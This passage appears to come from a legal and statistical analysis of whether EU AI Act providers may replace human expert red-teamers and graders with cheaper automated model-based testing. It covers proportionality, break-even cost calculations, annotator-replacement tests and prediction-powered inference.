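| Directive 2010/75/EU, Article 3(10) | "taking into consideration the costs and advantages" | The technique is too expensive for the sector, so it is not "available" |
| GDPR, Articles 25 and 32; NIS2, Article 21 | "the cost of implementation" | The technique is state of the art, but its cost is out of proportion to the risk |
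| US negligence law | "whether B is less than L multiplied by P" | The precaution costs more than the harm it would prevent |
| British safety law | "so far as is reasonably practicable" | The cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk |

### Article 55 and its silence on cost

Article 55(1)(a), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains none of these phrases, but a provider could still reasonably argue that cost counts. Schmitz treats the state of the art as independent of cost because the GDPR lists cost separately. Article 55 has no such list, so "state of the art" might already include cost, as it does in the Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive. "Best available techniques" also includes cost. Germany's emissions statute uses both "state of the art" and "best available techniques", and Schmitz reports a consensus that the two are closely connected in that context.

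Article 50(2) of the AI Act, on marking AI-generated content, weakens this reply. It requires providers to consider "the costs of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art". If the state of the art already included cost, there would be no need to mention cost separately. The drafters evidently knew how to add a cost factor, but they did not include one in Article 55.

The provider's better argument is proportionality. Paragraph 2(d) of the AI Act's *Article 56*, which guides the writing of codes of practice, requires measures for assessing and managing systemic risks to be "proportionate to the risks" and to take account of "their severity and probability". This test compares the measure with the risk rather than with the provider's budget, and it can increase the duty, because a severe risk calls for more testing. But judging whether a measure is proportionate requires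 considering how burdensome it is, so cost matters at least indirectly.

A provider's size also matters, but mostly for small firms. Recital 109 of the AI Act calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply, which "should not represent an excessive cost". Article 56(5) lets performance indicators and reporting commitments vary with a provider's size and capacity. Neither provision lowers the required quality of the tests.

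### Proportionality in the Code

The Code's drafters changed their account of proportionality. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a measure must be suitable for its purpose, be necessary to achieve it, and impose no burden "excessive in relation to the end sought to be achieved". These conditions closely follow the general test of proportionality in EU law.

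The final text is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Its recital (c) makes the degree of scrutiny, especially the detail of documents and reports, proportionate to the systemic risk. Under the same recital, providers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary, which keeps the first two conditions of the 2024 draft and drops the one about excessive burdens.

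The drafters may have deleted the third condition because they thought it redundant, not because they rejected it. General EU law already requires the AI Office to respect proportionality. But a provider can no longer cite the Code to argue that a suitable and necessary test is too expensive.

Recital (h) allows simplified compliance, "as proportionate", for small and medium-sized enterprises and for slightly larger firms called small mid-caps. It gives exemption from some reporting commitments as an example. The Code also lets these firms give less detail in their reports to the AI Office and ask the Office for help with external evaluations, but it does not call for weaker tests. The EU generally defines a small mid-cap as having fewer than 750 employees, so the largest providers could not use these concessions.

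The Code treats money for evaluations mainly as something the provider has to supply. Samwald and colleagues write in recital (e) that risk assessment merits "significant investment of time and resources", and Appendix 3.4 requires adequate staffing and adequate budgets for computing and engineering.

### Whether cost can excuse a weaker test

These provisions support two readings. On the narrow reading, a provider may consider cost only when choosing between tests that protect equally well. If an automated test finds everything a panel of experts would, the panel is not necessary, and the provider may choose the cheaper method. On the broad reading, the provider may also use a somewhat weaker test when the stronger one would be too expensive for the risk involved.

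The broad reading draws on Article 56(2)(d) and the general principle of proportionality. It also avoids absurd results. Few regulators would insist on a second panel of fifty virologists if it had one chance in a billion of finding something new.

The narrow reading fits the text better. Article 55 does not mention cost, the Code dropped the condition about excessive burdens, and the concessions to small firms mostly concern paperwork. Article 17(2), which the European Union reworded in its 2026 amendment, also supports this reading. It lets providers of high-risk AI systems adapt their quality management to their size, but they must still respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required". The provision does not apply to Article 55, but it shows that legislators can let a company's size affect how it complies without lowering the standard it must meet.

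The broad reading probably still matters in deciding how much testing is enough. A provider that uses the right method could cite proportionality to justify using five experts instead of fifty, or repeating a test three times instead of thirty. It would be much harder to justify using no experts on that ground where a model cannot yet replace them.

A cheaper test may also create costs elsewhere. When a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, Measure 4.1 requires it to add a safety margin that reflects the possibility that its evaluations failed to bring out everything the model can do. A provider with a weaker test needs a wider margin, which could mean stronger safeguards, a restricted release or no release. Any of these might cost more than the experts.

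### Equal results at a lower price

Recital (f) is the most favorable provision for automation because it provides for recognition of more efficient methods with "equal or superior safety or security outcomes". In a close parallel, Article 3(14) of the EU emissions directive defines an "emerging technique" as a novel one that could protect people and the environment better than existing techniques, or protect them at least as well and save more money. A technique can qualify based on what it could achieve "if commercially developed". Recital (f) is stricter because the provider has to demonstrate the result.

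The "outcome" of a test is less obvious. A test does not make a model safer by itself, so the natural measure is how many dangerous flaws it finds in time for the provider to act on them. The number of attacks is a poor substitute. Running 100,000 automated attacks for the price of one expert's working week does not show an equal outcome if the expert would have found a flaw that all of those attacks missed.

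A provider could meet recital (f) by finding the same flaws for less money. It could also spend the savings on more testing and find more flaws for the same money. The second might be easier to show because the advantage could be large. But the recital only provides for recognition and does not exempt the provider from the Code's rules on expert staff and external evaluators.

### A break-even example

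If cost could excuse a weaker test, a calculation modelled on Hand's formula would show how good an automated test still had to be. All the figures are assumed. A panel of experts costs €2 million and an automated test costs €100,000, so automation saves €1.9 million. There is a 1% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, and the expected harm if the test misses it is €10 billion.

Automation adds to the expected harm only if it makes a miss more likely. It breaks even when

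saving = chance of a flaw × harm if missed × increase in the chance of missing it

With these figures, the allowed increase in the miss rate is €1.9 million / (0.01 × €10 billion) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. If the experts would miss 10% of such flaws, the automated test may miss up to 11.9%. If it missed 15%, the provider would save €1.9 million but add €5 million of expected harm, mostly to other people.

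A stricter rule, closer to the British one, might require the saving to be at least ten times the added risk. The added risk could then be at most €190,000, and the automated test's miss rate could be at most 0.19 percentage points higher than the experts'.

The limit depends heavily on guesses about the flaw and the harm:

| Assumed chance of a flaw | Assumed harm if missed | Break-even increase in misses | If the saving must be ten times the added risk |
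|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €1 billion | 19 points | 1.9 points |
| 0.1% | €10 billion | 19 points | 1.9 points |
| 1% | €10 billion | 1.9 points | 0.19 points |
| 10% | €10 billion | 0.19 points | 0.019 points |

Nobody knows the chance of a dangerous flaw in a new model to within a factor of ten, so a provider could get almost any answer it wanted by choosing its assumptions. Counting delay as a cost gives it even more room to do this. If the experts hold up a launch and the provider includes €20 million of lost profit, the saving rises to €21.9 million and the break-even point to 21.9 points. Negligence law can count time as part of the burden, but the Code requires a provider to give its evaluators adequate time.

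The example also compares only two options, and a provider usually has others. Suppose it could pay experts €300,000 to read a sample of the automated results. With a 1% chance of a flaw and €10 billion of harm, this would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of missing the flaw by more than 0.3 percentage points. A provider that applied the formula properly would have to consider each such option, and could not justify dropping all the experts by showing that the full panel was too expensive.

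### Whether a study could measure the difference

To find out whether an automated test misses 1.9 points more than experts do, researchers would need a large set of models or safeguards with known flaws. If both methods miss about 10% of the flaws and each works on its own set of *n* flaws, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / *n*)

The margin falls to 1.9 points at about 1,900 flaws per method and to 0.19 points at about 190,000. Testing both methods on the same flaws would reduce the number needed if they tend to miss the same ones. If the two disagreed on only 4% of the flaws, a margin of 1.9 points would take about 430 flaws, but a margin of 0.19 points would still take about 43,000.

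The existing comparisons of people and automated attackers are far too small for this. Nasr and colleagues covered 29 scenarios, which would give a margin of about 15 points under the same formula. Crucible had only 30 challenges, and its users' many attempts at each one do not add new flaws.

In a larger study, someone would still have to label which answers reveal a real flaw, and experts disagree about that far more often than once in 500 cases. Researchers could avoid some of the disagreement by planting flaws, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. They therefore won't be able to detect a difference of 0.19 points for the foreseeable future, and detecting one of 1.9 points would take a much bigger and more careful study than anyone has run.

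Small studies can still detect large differences. If experts found 90% of the flaws and an automated test found 40%, a few dozen flaws would be enough to rule the automated test out. A few dozen could also be enough to approve an automated test where little harm is possible. If the bookshop chatbot reveals a book's ending, it does almost no harm, so its developer could accept many more missed flaws and would hardly need a study.

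When nobody can measure whether an automated test is worse than expert testing, the outcome of a case may depend on who has the burden of proof. In an American negligence suit, the injured person normally has to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care, so the uncertainty helps the provider. Section 40 of the British Act instead requires an accused employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Code is closer to the British rule. Recital (f) leaves the provider to demonstrate equal or better results, and recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data. A signatory that replaced its experts to save €1.9 million could not defend the decision by saying that no study had found the automated test to be worse.

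## When a model may replace a human expert

When testing for a dangerous capability, human experts choose which harms to look for, attack the target model, score its responses, check the grader and judge what the results mean. Another model can already take over much of the attacking and scoring, but it can only help with the other three tasks.

### The five jobs

| Job | What a model can do | What the expert still does |
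|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms | Assist: suggest scenarios and expand a list | Decides which harms matter and looks for ones nobody listed |
| Attacking | Replace most people for prompt injection; reduce the hours for weapons risks | Supplies approaches that depend on specialist knowledge |
| Scoring responses | Replace people where software or a layperson could confirm the result; reduce expert hours elsewhere | Reads a sample, plus the answers that might work |
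| Checking the grader | Assist: find responses on which graders disagree | Labels a sample independently |
| Judging results | Assist: calculate intervals and summarize transcripts | Decides whether the help would matter to a real attacker |

Choosing which harms to test for is hard to hand over to a model because the finished test looks just as complete when it leaves out a risk that a virologist would have added.

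The entry on attacking is provisional for weapons risks because no study has compared domain experts with an attacker model on the same target. An attacker model can at least save a virologist time by trying thousands of variations on an approach the virologist suggests, even if it could not have found the approach alone.

A model can't take over checking the grader, because someone would then have to check that model too. In a related result, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that ranking models reliably requires continued sampling of human opinion unless the judge is perfect. Humans also have to check the grader again for each new target, and Fiedler wants evaluators to justify any sharing of human labels between targets.

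Judging results requires knowledge of how real projects fail, and the Code of Practice's staffing requirement means the team must include someone with that knowledge anyway.

That leaves scoring, where the savings are largest and statisticians have done the most work. They have studied whether a model may replace the experts entirely and, if not, how many expert labels a provider still needs.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

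*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators, the people who label responses. The procedure needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 labeled items, but it does not require known correct answers. The model passes if it agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with one another.

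Suppose three virologists each label the same 100 responses as harmful or harmless, and a grader labels them too. The test then has five steps:

1. Leave one virologist out. For each response, calculate what share of the other two agree with the grader, and what share agree with the virologist who was left out.
2. Count the responses on which the grader does at least as well as that virologist, and those on which the virologist does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
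3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the virologist's share minus an allowance, ε (epsilon), for the lower cost of the model.
4. Repeat this for each virologist, then apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected proportion of false wins when someone runs several related tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of virologists against whom the grader's result is still significant. The grader passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

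Suppose that, on 100 responses, the grader and the first virologist tie on 72, the virologist does better on 18, and the grader does better on 10. The grader is then at least as good on 82% and the virologist on 90%. With an allowance of 0.2, the grader has to exceed 70%, which it does with a p-value of about 0.012. Suppose the other two comparisons give p-values of 0.004 and 0.21. For three tests, the correction compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with thresholds of about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The two smallest are below their thresholds, so the grader wins two of the three comparisons and passes with a winning rate of 67%.

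With an allowance of 0.1, the grader would have to beat 80% in the first comparison. Its 82% would no longer be significantly higher, so it would probably fail.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. But experts had labeled only three of the datasets, and the models did worse on those even though the allowance was largest there. Without worked examples in the prompt, two models passed on one of the three (ratings of emotional support for queer youth) and none passed on the other two. With four examples, two models passed on one of those two, a set of summaries. No model passed on the other, a comparison of chatbot conversations.

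A model can also pass the test on one part of a task and fail it on another. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on features involving color but struggled with shape. A provider should therefore run the test separately for virology, chemistry and hacking, and apply the correction across all the comparisons.

The models in that study are old. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) applied a newer version of the test to 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a provider can't assume that a grader that passed on other tasks would also pass on dangerous biology.

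### Passing without finding any harm

The original test has a weakness that matters a great deal for safety, because it can pass a grader that misses every harmful response. Suppose only 5 of the 100 responses are harmful and the three virologists agree on all 100. A grader that calls everything harmless matches them on 95 responses and loses to each virologist on the other 5. With an allowance of 0.2, it only has to match them on more than 80% of responses, so it wins all three comparisons. It passes with a winning rate of 100%, and it would also pass with an allowance of 0.1.

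In a similar case in the study, human annotators gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and the only model that passed on that measure, Mistral 7B, also gave mostly top scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases. A provider should do that or report the grader's recall separately.

The newer test is less exposed to this problem. It draws panels of human labels, replaces one label in each panel with the model's, and measures how much the panel's chance-corrected agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. The virologists in the example agree perfectly, so no increase is allowed. The grader that clears everything would cut the agreement score from 1 to about 0.48 and fail. Omar and colleagues report that in simulations their test made more correct decisions than the original.

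Both tests take human opinion as the standard, so the result depends on which people are chosen. For a provider with only one virologist, Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that tests whether the model matches the virologist better than non-experts do. Passing would justify replacing the non-experts, but it wouldn't show that the model is as good as another virologist. A provider could also make passing easier by picking weak annotators. Calderon and colleagues admit that the test can't fully prevent this, and they want researchers to publish details of the annotators and how closely they agreed with each other.

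### The allowance for cost

The allowance ε is how much agreement someone will give up for a cheaper rater. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for trusted experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Experts get the largest figure partly because they cost the most and partly because their labels are more reliable. The result depends heavily on ε. Almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05.

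This resembles a legal cost factor, but unlike Judge Hand's formula, it mostly leaves out the probability and size of the loss. The suggested allowances depend on who the annotators are, not on what they label, so a virologist rating pandemic risks and a literary critic rating sonnets would both get an allowance of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues say that researchers may consider the consequences of mistakes, and that high-stakes fields can demand a higher winning rate. For dangerous biology, the allowance would have to be much smaller.

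Including an allowance in a statistical test also doesn't make it legally permissible. Article 55 doesn't mention cost, and whether cost can justify an allowance is disputed, so a provider that chose 0.2 because virologists are expensive would be assuming that it can. The provider couldn't set the allowance to zero either, because the grader would then have to be significantly better than the experts, and one that was exactly as good would nearly always fail. Any test of equal quality needs some allowance for chance, so the provider can defend a small one on statistical grounds without relying on cost.

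A small allowance makes the test expensive. Suppose the grader and a virologist are equally good, and one does better than the other on 28% of the responses, as in the example. With an allowance of 0.02, the test would need about 1,900 responses to give the grader a 50% chance of winning that comparison, before any correction for multiple tests. Three virologists would have to label each response, which would cost €171,000 at an assumed €30 per label, compared with €9,000 for the 100 responses in the example.

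### Correcting model grades with expert labels

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to validating a grader once and then relying on it alone, because agreement between experts and models varies too much within a task. In one study that Kim cites, agreement on 21 aspects of empathic communication ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 on a chance-corrected scale. The usual procedure also discards the expert labels after validation. Kim would keep those labels in the final result and use the model's ratings as a supplement.

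The best-known way to do this comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). A model scores every response and experts label a small random sample. The sample shows how far the model's scores are off, and the evaluator corrects the overall result accordingly. For a success rate, the estimate is

corrected rate = expert rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate outside the sample − grader's rate in the sample)

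The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the grader gets. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the expert labels, and when λ is 1, it is the same as the original method's estimate.

Suppose a test produces 10,500 responses and experts read a random 500. They find 35 harmful ones, or 7%. The grader flagged 30 of those 35 and also 35 harmless ones, so it flagged 13% of the sample. It flagged 12% of the other 10,000 responses. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly more suspicious responses than the rest of the test, and the expert rate of 7% is probably a little high. With λ = 1, the corrected rate is 7% + (12% − 13%) = 6%.

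In this case the original method (λ = 1) widens the 95% margin of error from about 2.2 percentage points with expert labels alone to 2.5, because the grader's many false alarms add noise. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing λ from the data. Here the best value is about 0.43, which gives a corrected rate of 6.6% and a margin of 1.8 points. Experts alone would have needed about 750 labels for the same margin, so the grader saved about 250.

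*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the grader is badly biased. The provider also doesn't have to assume that recall and specificity carry over from an older dataset, because the labels come from the test itself. But the sample has to be random, and the method treats the experts as correct, so if they all overlook the same flaw in a protocol, the corrected rate won't reflect it.

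The gains vary in practice. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared two correction methods on four collections of short texts. On average, both came closer to the reference result than a small number of expert labels alone, but the method that did better overall was less consistent across datasets.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the target model, any such correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. A provider that would have needed 1,000 labels still needs at least 500, however many responses the grader scores.

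The result depends on these assumptions:

- Experts and the grader both give yes-or-no scores, and the expert's score counts as the truth.
- The provider wants to estimate an average, such as the share of safe responses, with a method that is right on average.
- Experts label a random sample.
- The grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the target succeeds at its own task.

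In a safety test, the target succeeds when it responds safely, so the last assumption has little to do with which model is more capable. If a target gives harmful responses 5% of the time, the limit applies to any grader that disagrees with the experts on 5% or more of the responses. The safer the target, the more accurate a grader has to be to avoid the limit. For a target that fails 0.5% of the time, a grader would have to agree with the experts on more than 99.5% of responses.

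The proof has two parts. The first shows that the reduction in expert labels depends only on ρ, the correlation between the expert's scores and the grader's. Even with unlimited model grades, the provider has to estimate the grader's error from the expert labels, and that estimate is uncertain. The best possible correction reduces the number of labels needed from *n* to *n*(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues show this with the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any estimate that is right on average. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ reaches the limit, so a different formula wouldn't reduce the number further.

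The second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half under the last assumption. Dorner and colleagues write ρ² in terms of the target's success rate, the grader's agreement with the experts and its accuracy on the target's failures, then search for the highest value. It comes closest to one half when the grader catches every failure and all its mistakes are false alarms. Suppose the target fails on a share *f* of the responses and the grader makes exactly as many mistakes. It then flags 2*f* of the responses, and half of its flags are wrong. The formula becomes

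ρ² = (1 − 2*f*) / (2(1 − *f*))

At *f* = 5%, this is 0.47, so the grader saves 47% of the labels. As *f* approaches zero, the saving approaches 50% but never reaches it.

A grader can agree with experts on most responses and still not reduce the number of expert labels needed. If the target model fails 5% of the time and the grader flags a random 5% of responses, the grader agrees with the experts on 90.5% of them and its flag rate matches the true failure rate. But its flags have zero correlation with the experts' labels, so it saves no labels, and the provider can't know that the rate is right without paying for them.

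Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on a multiple-choice benchmark and a benchmark of chatbot conversations. With yes-or-no scores, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two on the multiple-choice questions. Letting the grader give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but a version of the limit still holds for prediction-powered inference.

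### What the limit does to the bill

Suppose a provider needs the precision of 1,000 expert labels, which would cost €30,000 at €30 each. Under the limit, it must still buy at least 500, for €15,000. Model grading adds little to that cost. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that annotating 1,000 texts cost $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with about $500 for crowd workers. The provider also can't grade an unlimited number of responses, so it would need more than 500 expert labels. If the model graded 10,000 responses outside the expert sample, the provider would need about 525 labels in the best case, or €15,750.

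A more accurate grader can save more. Dorner and colleagues extend the theorem to graders that make fewer mistakes than the target. If the grader makes half as many, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 4, and if it makes a fifth as many, the maximum rises to 10. The table applies this to a target that gives harmful responses 5% of the time, assuming unlimited model grades. The last column is for a grader that catches every harmful response, so all its mistakes are false alarms.

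| Grader's mistakes | Maximum factor | Lowest possible expert bill | Bill if all mistakes are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of responses | 2 | €15,000 | €15,800 |
| 2.5% of responses | 4 | €7,500 | €10,500 |
| 1% of responses | 10 | €3,000 | €5,300 |

A grader that is slightly more accurate than the target helps little if its mistakes fall on the responses that matter. The grader in the earlier example was 95.5% accurate overall but only 55% accurate on the difficult responses. The assumption doesn't apply to it because its overall accuracy is slightly higher than the target's 95% rate of safe responses. But ρ² is only about 0.28, and the bill would be about €21,700.

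### Ways around the limit

The most promising way to get a much better grader is to make grading easier than the target's task. For exploits, software can do the grading entirely by checking whether the exploit ran. For a question about a virus, an expert could write down in advance which details a working answer must contain, and the grader could look for them. The expert would then be paid once per question instead of once per response. This fails if the target finds a route the expert left out, so someone would still have to read unusual answers.

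Experts can also read more of the responses on which the grader is unreliable. The theorem assumes a purely random sample, but a provider can divide the responses into groups and sample each at a different rate. In one of Kim's examples, the grader predicts expert ratings well for half of 1,000 items (ρ² = 0.8) and poorly for the rest (ρ² = 0.3). The design that matches the precision of 200 expert ratings with the fewest ratings takes 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. A badly chosen design needs 195. In the cases Kim examined, though, the best design needed at most 12.9% fewer expert ratings than sampling both groups at the same rate. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) extends this approach with a rule for deciding, item by item, whether to pay for the better rater. The rule helps most when the cheap rater's errors are concentrated in certain kinds of item.

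Adding more model graders improves scoring less than one might expect. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The whole panel estimated the distribution of people's answers only about as well as two to four human labels per question would. The models made many of the same errors, and by extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar models would have added almost nothing.

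The most extreme option is to use no expert labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates each grader's error rates from the pattern of agreement among several graders. This method requires the graders' errors to be independent after accounting for features such as item difficulty. The paper recommends expert labels when independence is doubtful and an evaluator can collect them. Independence is very doubtful in safety tests because graders of jailbreak responses have tended to make the same mistakes.

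None of these proposals contradicts the theorem, since each drops an assumption. A provider that claims to need only 50 expert labels instead of 1,000 should therefore be able to say which assumption its test drops.

### Which responses the experts should read

The limit concerns how much work it takes to estimate a rate. A provider also wants to find individual dangerous responses, and random sampling is a poor way to do that. If experts read a random 500 of 10,000 responses, they have a 95% chance of missing any particular dangerous response.

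Suppose 100 of the 10,000 responses are harmful. The grader catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 297 of the 9,900 harmless ones, for a total of 377 flags. At €30 per label, the provider could choose among four designs:

| Design | Expert labels and cost | Harmful responses the experts find | What the provider learns about the true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | None | None | The grader reports 3.8%, and nothing in the test reveals the error |
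| Random audit | 500, €15,000 | About 5 | An estimate that is right on average, give or take roughly 0.8 points |
| Review of flagged responses | 377, €11,310 | 80 | The rate is at least 0.8% |
| Flagged responses plus a random sample of 123 others | 500, €15,000 | 80, rarely more | The rate is at least 0.8% and probably no more than about 3.1% |

Replacing the human expert entirely is defensible only if the provider already has good evidence about the grader's errors on this kind of response. Passing one of the annotator tests would help, provided the test covered the same subject and similar attacks, and the provider had checked the grader's recall.

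Reviewing the flagged responses finds by far the most harmful responses for the money, so it appeals to a provider that wants to fix its model. It also removes every false alarm. But it misses the 20 harmful responses that the grader cleared, which are probably not a random sample. They may all be about one subject that the grader scores poorly, or have a polite tone that leads to wrong scores.

AI judges can miss a much larger share of errors in one dataset than in another. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two AI judges looked for wrong labels in image benchmarks. They found about two thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator identified in part of one benchmark, but almost none of those in another. A reviewer who looked only at the flagged images would have thought the second benchmark was nearly free of errors.

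The last design in the table addresses this, but 123 labels give only an imprecise estimate. Each response in that sample represents about 78 others. If the experts find nothing harmful, the estimate is 0.8%. If they find one harmful response, it rises to about 1.6%. The experts would have to read about 2,500 of the responses the grader had cleared, without finding a harmful one, to be 95% confident that fewer than 10 harmful responses remained among those cleared. That would cost €75,000. Recall is therefore the expensive measure to verify, and a better grader doesn't lower the cost, because the harmful responses it misses are rarer and harder to find.

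For weapons risks, the combined design is still the best of the four. Experts should read every flagged response that might work and sample the cleared ones at known rates, with higher rates in subjects where the grader has done badly before. Known rates let the provider weight each label correctly. If the experts instead pick cleared responses that look interesting, they may find more harm, but the provider can't use their findings to estimate the rate of harm.

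Expert labels are hard to compare across tests when the experts change, but combining them with a model grader can reduce this problem. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions that relies on human evaluators, notes that a different group would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes infeasible once the original experts are unavailable. A provider that tests several models a year will face the same problem with virologists. It could use the same model grader for every test and have each new panel relabel some responses from the previous test, which would help separate a change in the experts from a change in the model.
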